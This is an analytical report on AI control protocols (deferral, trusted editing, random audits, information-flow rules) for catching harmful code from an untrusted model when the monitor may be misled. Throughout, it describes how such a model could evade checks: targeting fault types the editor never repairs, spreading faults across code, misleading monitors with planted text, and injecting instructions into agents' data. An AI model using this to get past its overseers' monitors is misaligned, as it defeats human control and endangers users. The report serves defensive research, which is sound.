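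The robust method scores 5.8 points lower than the standard method when nobody attacks and 32.6 points higher under the general attack, so it does better overall if more than about 15% of the images are attacked. In a test on detecting objects in photographs, the loss without an attack was only 0.5 points, with the robust method scoring 43.9 and the standard method 44.4. Under attack, the robust method scored 39.0, compared with 9.7 for the standard method.

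These results are good evidence that an opponent can ruin deferral by attacking only the routing, and that training can prevent much of the damage. They are weaker evidence about a compromised monitor, because the attacker in the theory can make only limited changes to an input, while the untrusted model writes the whole output that the monitor reads.

Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the alterations affect the router but not the experts' answers. In the deferral formula, the opponent can therefore change t but not q. Their guarantee does not cover the 7% case, in which the trusted model is also misled. The invoice company would still have to find out separately how its trusted model behaves when it reads the older download function with the missing account check.

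## What trusted editing removes and what it leaves

Trusted editing avoids most of the quality loss that false alarms cause under deferral, because the editor keeps whatever looks harmless. But any harm the editor overlooks stays in the released code.

### Four steps that can each fail

Editing makes a harmful output safe only if the suspicion score triggers an edit, the editor finds the fault, and the edit removes it without adding a new one. For example, the function that approves any invoice request with a special reference number is left unedited if its score is too low. An editor that misses the branch handling that number may tidy only the code around it. An editor that finds the branch may make it reject one number but still accept others, or may delete the account check along with the branch.

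Only the decision to edit depends on the monitor's score. Once an edit begins, the editor can look for faults the same way whether the function scored 0.51 or 0.99. Other steps also depend on the monitor if the company gives the editor the monitor's explanation or uses the monitor to approve the edited version. A compromised monitor could then direct the editor to the wrong lines or approve an edit that changed nothing important.

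Research on vulnerability repair divides the work in much the same way. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes locating the vulnerability, writing a patch and validating it, often by running a known exploit and the project's ordinary tests. Trusted editing usually has no known exploit to run, because the monitor has only flagged a possible fault.

### The harm rate under editing

Let e be the share of harmful outputs that the system edits, and b the share of harmless ones. Let r be the chance that an edit removes the harm from a harmful output, and i the chance that an edit adds a flaw to a harmless one. Because r covers both finding the fault and removing it, an editor that finds 90% of faults and fully removes 89% of those has an r of about 0.8.

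A harmful output becomes safe with probability er, and a harmless one becomes harmful with probability bi. Therefore

harm rate = p(1 − er) + (1 − p)bi.

Suppose p is 5%, b is 5%, r is 0.8 and i is 0.02. With a sound monitor (e = 0.9), the system edits 45 of the 50 harmful functions in 1,000 and repairs 36, which leaves 14. It also edits about 48 of the 950 harmless functions and adds a flaw to one of them, so the harm rate is 1.5%. If e falls to 0.05, the system edits harmful functions no more often than harmless ones. It repairs only 2 of the 50, and the harm rate is 4.9%.

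The last two columns of the table change one property of the editor at a time.

| What the system edits | r = 0.8, i = 0.02 | r = 0.4, i = 0.02 | r = 0.8, i = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs, sound monitor (e = 0.9) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Flagged outputs, half of harmful ones misscored (e = 0.45) | 3.3% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Flagged outputs, uninformative score (e = 0.05) | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
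| Flagged outputs, inverted score (e = 0) | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Every output (e = b = 1) | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.8% |

A manipulated score can't raise the harm rate above p + (1 − p)bi, which is 5.1% with the first editor. Deferral has a similar upper limit, but resampling five times with an inverted score produced a harm rate of 22.6% at the same p.

Even with a sound monitor, editing is less safe than blocking, which would have a harm rate of 0.5% with the same flags. Editing releases about 83 more harmless functions than blocking and 10 more harmful ones. It is safer than deferral only if more than about 11% of the trusted model's own attempts at the flagged tasks would be harmful.

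### Editing everything

A company can remove the trigger step by editing every output. The harm rate is then 2.9% regardless of the monitor's score, as long as the text that misled the monitor doesn't also mislead the editor. Of the 29 harmful functions per 1,000, 10 contain faults that the editor failed to remove, and 19 were harmless before the editor added flaws to them.

With the first editor, editing everything is safer than editing only flagged outputs when e is below about 55%. For a monitor that would otherwise catch 90% of harmful outputs, this means c, the share of harmful outputs that it scores as least suspicious, is above about 0.39. A company that can't estimate c may reasonably prefer to edit everything, with a harm rate of 2.9%, because the rate from editing only flagged outputs could be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.1%.

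The choice also depends heavily on i, because most of the edited functions were harmless before editing. If i is 0.05, editing everything raises the harm rate to 5.8%, which is worse than using no protocol. If i is below about 0.4%, editing everything is safer than editing only flagged outputs, even when the monitor is sound.

Editing is also less useful when harm is rare. It lowers the harm rate only if

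e/b > (1 − p)i / (pr).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which equals 1 when the company edits everything. The right side is 0.48 in this example, so editing still reduces harm if the ratio is somewhat below 1. If p were 2%, the right side would be 1.2, and editing everything would raise the harm rate from 2% to 2.4%.

### How often editors find and remove faults

An r of 0.8 is optimistic for an editor that has to find the fault itself. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models the source files containing 23 real Python vulnerabilities. The models had to find each flaw and write a patch that made the original exploit fail. The best model repaired 5 of the 23, and the average repair rate was about 7%. The most common failure was looking in the wrong place, typically in 60–78% of attempts. Telling the models what type of vulnerability to look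 for helped only slightly. These models are more than a year old, so a current trusted model may do better.

The editor's tools also matter. Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vul4Py*, tested several systems on 100 Python vulnerabilities and told each system which lines the human fix had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 4 of them when it had to write a patch in one pass, and 41 inside OpenHands, a framework that let it run code, see tests fail and revise its work. A company that allows its editor only one pass should therefore expect a lower r. However, some of the gain came from access to the benchmark's own tests, which an editor acting on a suspicion would not have.

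The best recent systems nearly always stop a known exploit, but many of their patches fail stricter tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used the tests that developers wrote alongside their own fixes for 112 bugs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran further exploits for the same fault and checked that harmless inputs still gave the right output. Bui and colleagues ran each project's ordinary tests, then compared the patches with the developers' fixes by hand.

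| Benchmark | System | Stopped the known exploit | Passed the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Bui and colleagues | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 41% |

Some of the patches in the gap between the columns are secure. In *PatchBench*, 81.7% of the Codex patches blocked every exploit tried, and most of the remaining loss came from patches that changed how the program treated harmless inputs. This suggests a strong agent with a crash report can reach an r of about 0.8. The tasks were also harder than average, because Shen and colleagues chose faults outside the functions listed in the crash report. But the trusted model is assumed to be the weaker of the company's two models and would have no crash report.

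Patches often fail because they fix the symptom rather than the cause. In one *PatchBench* example, a compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. The compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly, so other functions could crash and some inputs would silently give wrong results.

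Human programmers also leave partial fixes. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. The flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. If the folder was called "target", a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" still passed the check, because its name begins with the same letters. The developers did not close this gap until 2025.

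Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent patches a program and another attacks the result. On 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacker found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one. When the patching agent revised its patch after each successful attack, the final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of exploits, compared with 78.1% for patches written in one pass. An editor's r therefore depends partly on how hard somebody tries to break the edited code.

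A project's existing tests are a poor substitute for such attacks. Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude models, and at least about 95% of each generation's patches passed the existing tests, but only 44% to 61% passed the developers' new ones. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) examined 319 patches that a Gemini Flash model wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities. About 10% passed every functional test but were still open to attack. Among patches for faulty permissions, the category closest to the invoice function, the figure was 7 in 20. That rate is very uncertain because the 20 patches cover only about four vulnerabilities. Still, a company that relies on its existing tests would have accepted all seven.

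### Silent failures in agentic repair

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, their term for code that passes the available checks but is still insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, systems that let a language model work in several steps or roles. Some tasks asked for a secure version of insecure code and others for a fix to a real vulnerability. This produced 1,030 usable traces, each a record of one framework's work on one task. Automatic security checks flagged 252 suspicious cases, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures, about one in six of all traces.

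In 48.2% of the confirmed failures, the agent had omitted a protection that the task required. In another 21.2%, it had added a protection that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 30.6%, it had introduced a new vulnerability. The most common pattern, with 42 cases, was an edit that kept a dangerous function call but changed the code around it, for instance by renaming variables or adding a length check.

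In the editing formula, omitted and inadequate protections lower r, while new vulnerabilities raise i. The table's last column sets i at 5% because the 52 new vulnerabilities amount to 5% of all traces. This is only a rough guide, since Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure rather than to measure how common they are, and some of the new flaws were in configuration files that an editor of a single function would never write. The new flaws were also milder on average, with none rated critical, compared with 17 of the 82 omissions.

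Four of the frameworks divided the work among several AI roles, usually including a reviewer. The reviewers rarely flagged the security problem in the confirmed failures, but this doesn't show how often they caught such problems, because a fault that was caught and fixed would not have become a confirmed failure. Comparing the frameworks is more informative. Those with several roles produced 115 silent failures in roughly 600 traces (19%), while those with a single agent produced 55 in roughly 450 (12%). The reviewers evidently did not make up for the other disadvantages of dividing the work, such as the extra files these frameworks generated.

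Every role in every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the reviewers probably had the same weaknesses as the writers. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks left the same type of vulnerability in the code. The results can't show how often a different model would have caught these vulnerabilities. Current models should do better.

Newer models may also add fewer flaws. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compares AI and human fixes for real software issues in the SWE-bench benchmark. Across the whole benchmark, Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities and the human developers introduced 12. On the smaller test portion, GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and the developers 2. The two comparisons cover different sets of issues, but the second suggests that even a small recent model can add almost as few vulnerabilities as human developers. If the company's editor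 adds that few, editing everything becomes much more attractive.

### Small edits and large ones

A careful editor still has to decide how much to change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how much more models change than a repair requires. They put one or two small errors into working solutions to 400 short Python problems, so they knew the minimal fix for each. In one case the minimal fix changed a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both fixes passed the same tests.

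The distance between two versions of the code is the number of tokens (names, symbols and keywords) that have to change to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is the distance for the model's repair minus the distance for the minimal fix. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than necessary.

Zhu and colleagues then added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. Even with smaller edits, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, one of the heaviest editors, the excess fell by nearly half, from 0.299 to 0.159.

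Large edits can do damage that the tests miss. Among 530 passing repairs with a high excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again instead of patching the existing code, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. In an example from Le and colleagues, PHP's range function crashed on some mixtures of input types. A defensive patch stopped the crash by rejecting such mixtures, including ones that PHP is supposed to accept. An invoice function edited this way might be secure but reject legitimate customers.

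Asking the editor to preserve the original code is riskier when its author may be hostile. In the tasks Zhu and colleagues built, the code was sound except for one or two small errors, so keeping it was the right policy. A company can't assume this about a function from the untrusted model, and the tests would not reveal a hidden branch that the editor had kept. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the most common failure was a light edit that left the dangerous call in place. Asking the editor to preserve code should therefore lower i and protect quality, but it could also lower r, and nobody has measured this effect when the harm is deliberately hidden.

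At the other extreme, an editor could discard the function and write a new one. If the editor relied on nothing in the original, the new function would be harmful with probability q, as under deferral. Then r is 1 − q and i is q, and the editing formula becomes the deferral formula. The company would also lose the stronger model's work on every edited task, as it does under deferral.

The right size of edit therefore depends on how likely the function is to be harmful. With a sound monitor, about half of the edited functions in the example are harmful, so a fairly large edit may be worth the loss of quality. When the company edits everything, 95% of the functions need no repair, so it should ask for small edits and allow the editor to change nothing. Zhu and colleagues did not test allowing the editor to change nothing, because every function in their experiment contained an error.

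### Accidental faults as a stand-in for deliberate ones

Nearly all the evidence on r comes from accidental vulnerabilities or from small errors that researchers inserted. This is not a problem for i, because the trusted model by assumption has no harmful aims, so any flaws it adds are accidents too.

Accidental faults can be harder for an editor to remove than crude sabotage. Many vulnerabilities consist of a missing check, and the editor has to work out what to add. The branch for the special reference number is extra code that the task doesn't need, so an editor that notices it can delete it without affecting legitimate customers. The value of r could therefore be higher for such branches than for the faults in the benchmarks.

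However, a model trying to get harmful code past the editor would have no reason to write such an obvious branch, and could choose the kinds of fault that the editor handles worst. In Al-Maamari's results, 45% of patches for infinite loops were correct, but none were correct in 40 attempts at faulty input validation. If the untrusted model's harmful outputs all shifted to a type that the editor never repairs, r would be zero, whatever its average had been. The harm rate would then be 5.1% with a sound monitor and 6.9% if the company edited everything.

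A model could also spread the harm across several places in the code. Al-Maamari found that vulnerabilities were harder for the AI model to repair when the human-written fix was larger, although the correlation was modest. An editor that sees only one function can't repair a fault that also depends on code elsewhere.

Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) partly tested disguised faults in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*. They used 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones, which an earlier project had made by altering the corrected code until the protection stopped working. In one artificial case, the check for a forbidden path was still there but examined the wrong variable. A saboteur might well write something similar, because a reader looking for the check would still find it.

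Between them, 14 models repaired 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because 17 of the 31 unrepaired artificial cases were variants of two vulnerabilities. The models were also old, and their training data may have included the public fixes for the real vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches from three newer agents closely matched the developers' historical fixes on another benchmark. Memorized fixes raise r on known vulnerabilities but help little with a new fault introduced by the untrusted model.

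Results on accidental faults are therefore a reasonable guide to how well an editor handles ordinary mistakes, but they probably overstate how well it would handle an opponent that can adapt. The invoice company could get a better estimate by having its engineers hide several types of fault in otherwise sound functions and mix these with harmless functions. It should measure r separately for each type and plan around the lowest value.

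## Shared failures, and safeguards that do not use the score

A company can combine protocols for more protection. For example, the trusted model could edit every function, and the system could then block any edited function that still gets a high suspicion score. A harmful function would get through only if the edit and the score both failed. If each fails on 10% of harmful functions and the failures are independent, both fail on 1%. But the same trusted model does the editing and the scoring, so the failures are unlikely to be independent.

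### Failures with a common cause

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as failures of several components that share a root cause. For example, a technician who miscalibrates two sensors in the same way can disable both. These failures matter because they can cancel the benefit of having a backup. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits the nuclear industry with leading the study of them.

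ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes a simple way to estimate their effect. It attributes a share β of each component's failures to the common cause and treats the rest as random. If two layers each fail with probability q, and the common cause always disables both, then

probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q at 10% and β at 30%, this is 3% + 0.5%, or about 3.5%. A third layer of the same kind would lower it only to about 3.03%, whereas three independent layers would all fail 0.1% of the time. Adding layers exposed to the common cause hardly helps once that cause accounts for most of the joint failures.

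Suppose the trusted model doesn't understand how time zones affect dates. It will give a low score to a function that exploits this, and will probably leave the fault in place when it edits the function. If it writes a substitute, it may make the same mistake and then approve it.

Shared failures make harm more likely only where one success would have been enough to stop it. In ordinary trusted editing, the monitor has to flag the function and the editor then has to repair it, so the harm gets through if either fails. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, 19% of harmful functions get through. If the trusted model always fails at both jobs on the same functions, only 10% do. Using one model for both jobs therefore loses little in ordinary editing, but it would be a mistake to count its second look at the same code as a separate layer of protection.

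A second monitor from another developer should have somewhat different blind spots, but a misleading comment in the function may lower both monitors' scores. The 3.5% figure also applies only when the misses are accidental. If an untrusted model found a kind of fault that both monitors miss, it could write only that kind, and both would fail every time.

### How often different models make the same mistake

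*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors, based on models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

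Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might well fall for the same ones. The reason makes little difference to a company that wants independent checks. The more important finding is that accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. With accuracy held constant, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so changing supplier is a weak way to get an independent monitor.

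Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models because they could not recognise right answers to questions they had got wrong. A weak trusted model that judges a stronger one may therefore raise extra false alarms. When it judges substitutes it wrote itself, it may instead miss errors, since it is likely to share any misunderstanding that caused them.

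Software engineers have dealt with this problem for longer, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority result. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote a missile-interception program from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

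Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, however, the average for three would have been below one. It was much higher because many programs often failed on the same input. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had read. Two monitors that read the same misleading code could likewise make the same mistake.

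Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found smaller gains on 224 programming-contest problems. Taking the majority of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have given. Using a mixture of models is worthwhile, but a company that multiplies their failure rates together will greatly overestimate its safety.

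A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often. For monitors, it might be better to treat a function as suspicious if any of them flags it. With the earlier figures, two monitors would then miss about 3.5% of harmful functions. This rule would also cause more false alarms, on up to 10% of harmless functions if each monitor wrongly flags 5%.

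### Limits that hold for any score

Since further AI checks may share the monitor's failures, a company also needs safeguards whose effect doesn't depend on a score. One is to check a random share a of the outputs that are about to go out. The untrusted model can't steer its harmful outputs away from a random choice. If the checks are reliable, they multiply the harm rate by 1 − a, whatever protocol comes before them. Blocking can't raise the harm rate above p, so blocking with random checks keeps it at or below

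p(1 − a).

If p is 5% and the company checks 20% of outputs, the limit on the harm rate is 4%. Resampling does not limit the harm rate to p. With five draws and an inverted score, the rate was 22.6%, and checking 20% of outputs would lower it only to 18.1%. The company would have to check 78% of outputs to bring it back to 5%.

The limit also assumes that the reviewer catches every harmful output. If the reviewer catches only a share v of them, the limit becomes p(1 − av). A reviewer who catches half of them lowers the limit only to 4.5%, and tired reviewers who approve nearly everything would barely change it.

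Random checks are an inefficient way to block harmful code. In 1,000 functions with 50 harmful ones, checking 200 at random prevents about 10 harmful releases, while a sound monitor finds 45 harmful functions among the 100 it ranks as most suspicious. Random checks are much more useful for detecting a compromised monitor. If such a monitor lets 25 harmful functions through in every 1,000, checking a random 5% would prevent only one or two of these releases on average, but it has a 72% chance of catching at least one. Investigating why that function got a low score may show the company that it can no longer trust the monitor.

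A fixed cap on draws limits the damage from resampling. If each draw has probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of n draws is harmful can't exceed np, even when draws for the same task are related. With p at 5%, a cap of two draws keeps the harm rate at or below 10%, and a cap of five at or below 25%. Only a cap of one draw, which means no resampling, guarantees a harm rate no higher than p.

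The cap sacrifices little safety when harm is rare. With a perfect score and p at 5%, two independent draws already reduce the harm rate to 0.25%. If p is 50%, two draws leave it at 25%, while five would reduce it to about 3%. A company that trusts its monitor might then regret the cap, but a model that writes harmful code half the time is a poor choice for the work with or without one.

Blocking an output instead of retrying limits harm more firmly, because removing outputs can never add harm. Blocking is most valuable on tasks where an injected instruction makes every draw harmful. However, it leaves work unfinished, since every false alarm blocks a harmless function that people must then write or customers must do without.

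The last safeguard limits what a harmful output can do. The invoice company could set up its database so that the download function can read only the invoices of the customer who is logged in. The hidden branch for the special reference number would still run, but the database would not return another customer's invoice. The harm rate as defined here would stay the same, because the company would still have released a harmful function. This safeguard is also in the spirit of the NCSC guidance that developers should limit the damage a misled model can do.

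Somebody has to design such limits and keep them up to date, and strict ones also block legitimate work. A support team that needs to see every customer's invoices would require a separate function with wider access and closer review. The limits also don't prevent all harm. A function that can read only the right customer's invoices could still show the wrong totals or delete a file it has permission to change.

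### Testing the monitor with known harmful code

Random checks find few harmful functions when harm is rare. To measure the monitor's miss rate more quickly, the company can plant functions it knows are harmful and count how many the monitor flags. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 100 independent tests is (1 − m)^100. This falls to 5% when m is about 3%, so zero misses would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 3%. One miss in 100 would raise the limit to 4.7%.

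If the 3% limit holds and p is 5%, the harm rate under blocking is at most 0.15%. Showing this from ordinary outputs would require checking about 2,000 functions and finding no harmful releases, because most ordinary outputs are harmless and so provide no evidence about misses.

The calculation is valid only if real harmful functions resemble the planted ones. Suppose a tenth of the real ones contain a kind of fault that the company didn't think to plant, and the monitor always misses it. The miss rate is then at least 10%, even though the monitor caught every planted function. An opponent could make that share much larger.

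In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, which shows the favourable case, every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial, which implies a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. The average rate in the trial was about 0.04%, well within that limit, because the later inputs came from the same random source. A user who knew which inputs a program got wrong could have made it fail every time.

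Planted functions should therefore look as much like the untrusted model's work as possible. Engineers could insert the faults into harmless functions the model has written, then mix these into the ordinary stream without telling the monitor. They must also ensure that none of these functions reaches customers. Even then, engineers would learn little from the tests about the untrusted model's influence over the score.

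A similar idea exists for human monitors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues used surprise repeat measurements for a similar purpose in a large trial with monitors who were already compromised.

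### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing business. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical factory in the study cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

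The trial covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the old system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

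Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The results were particularly bad for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit and repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Among the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the programme. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

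This is strong evidence that changing a monitor's circumstances can restore much of its value, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Some false reporting also continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

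A company could copy parts of this arrangement. It could choose the monitor itself and ensure that the untrusted model's approval never affects how the monitor is trained or whether it stays in use. It could also recheck a random sample of the monitor's judgements with a more reliable method, and look for suspicion scores that bunch just below the threshold, as the auditors' readings did below the legal limit.

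The auditors differ from a misled monitor in why their reports were false. They could have measured the pollution correctly but had a financial reason not to. A misled monitor may be wrong because the text deceives it, and better incentives won't fix that. Retraining it on the errors that random checks uncover might help, but the untrusted model could then exploit others. The repeat measurements were also more dependable than most code reviews, because an engineer with the right equipment can measure smoke from a boiler, while a reviewer may read a function carefully and still miss a hidden branch.

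### Designs that limit a misled model

If a company can't prevent a model from being misled, it can restrict the actions that follow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with serious consequences.

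In the dual-model design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without access to tools reads that text, and ordinary software stores its answer under a label such as "result 1". The privileged model can direct the software to put result 1 into an email without seeing what it contains.

A stricter version has the privileged model write a complete program before anything reads the untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the framework of Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) uses this design. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies that framework as CaMeL. Suppose a user wants an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Because the program is already fixed, a hidden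 instruction in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a step, but it can still change the text of the email.

The design therefore protects the choice of actions but not their content, which is a serious gap for a company whose product is code. In the safest option that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then sees no free text in which somebody could hide an instruction, but it also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

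Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much such restrictions reduce the work completed in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and gives each result the label of its least trusted source. Fixed rules then decide which actions are allowed, and no model's judgement can override them. FIDES also hides untrusted data from the planning model where it can, so that fewer actions break the rules.

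They tested it on a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in the data. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the rules, no attack that broke them succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
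|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The rules cut the basic agent's average completion rate across the four groups from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 points of that. Much of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with hidden data. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better. But some losses are deliberate, because the rules are supposed to stop a banking agent from following the instructions in an untrusted file, even if the user asks it to.

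Costa and colleagues' security result also excludes attacks that changed only the text of a message and broke no rule. For example, a hidden instruction could still make FIDES send an empty summary.

The same division applies to the trusted model's jobs. A company can require the monitor to return only a number between 0 and 1, so that a misled monitor can't pass instructions to the editor in an explanation. But the number can still be wrong, and the company uses it to decide whether to release the code. The editor has to return code, and a strict output format can't make code safe.

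Isolation suits deferral better, because the trusted model can write a substitute without reading the suspicious function. It could also work from a formatted list of functions instead of the whole repository, which would protect it from most hidden instructions. But it might then miss something it needs to know, like the safety check in the earlier GIF example. The company would have to decide whether it is more worried about hidden instructions or ordinary mistakes.

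Another drawback of labels is that anything a model derives from untrusted data becomes untrusted too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how this distrust spreads in groups of agents that share work. Direct links between agents slowed the spread, because fewer agents had to pass on data they didn't need. However, linking every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and the company has to monitor all of them. Even the best arrangement could not stop the spread completely. The simulation contained no language models and counted affected steps instead of failed tasks, so it is better evidence of how labels spread than of how much work a company would lose.

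If the invoice company labelled everything from the untrusted model as untrusted, the label would spread to the functions that model edited, later functions that call them, and reports that use their results. Within months, strict rules might block most of the company's software. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels. For code, that means a check reliable enough to clear a function for use, and a compromised monitor's suspicion score is not reliable enough.
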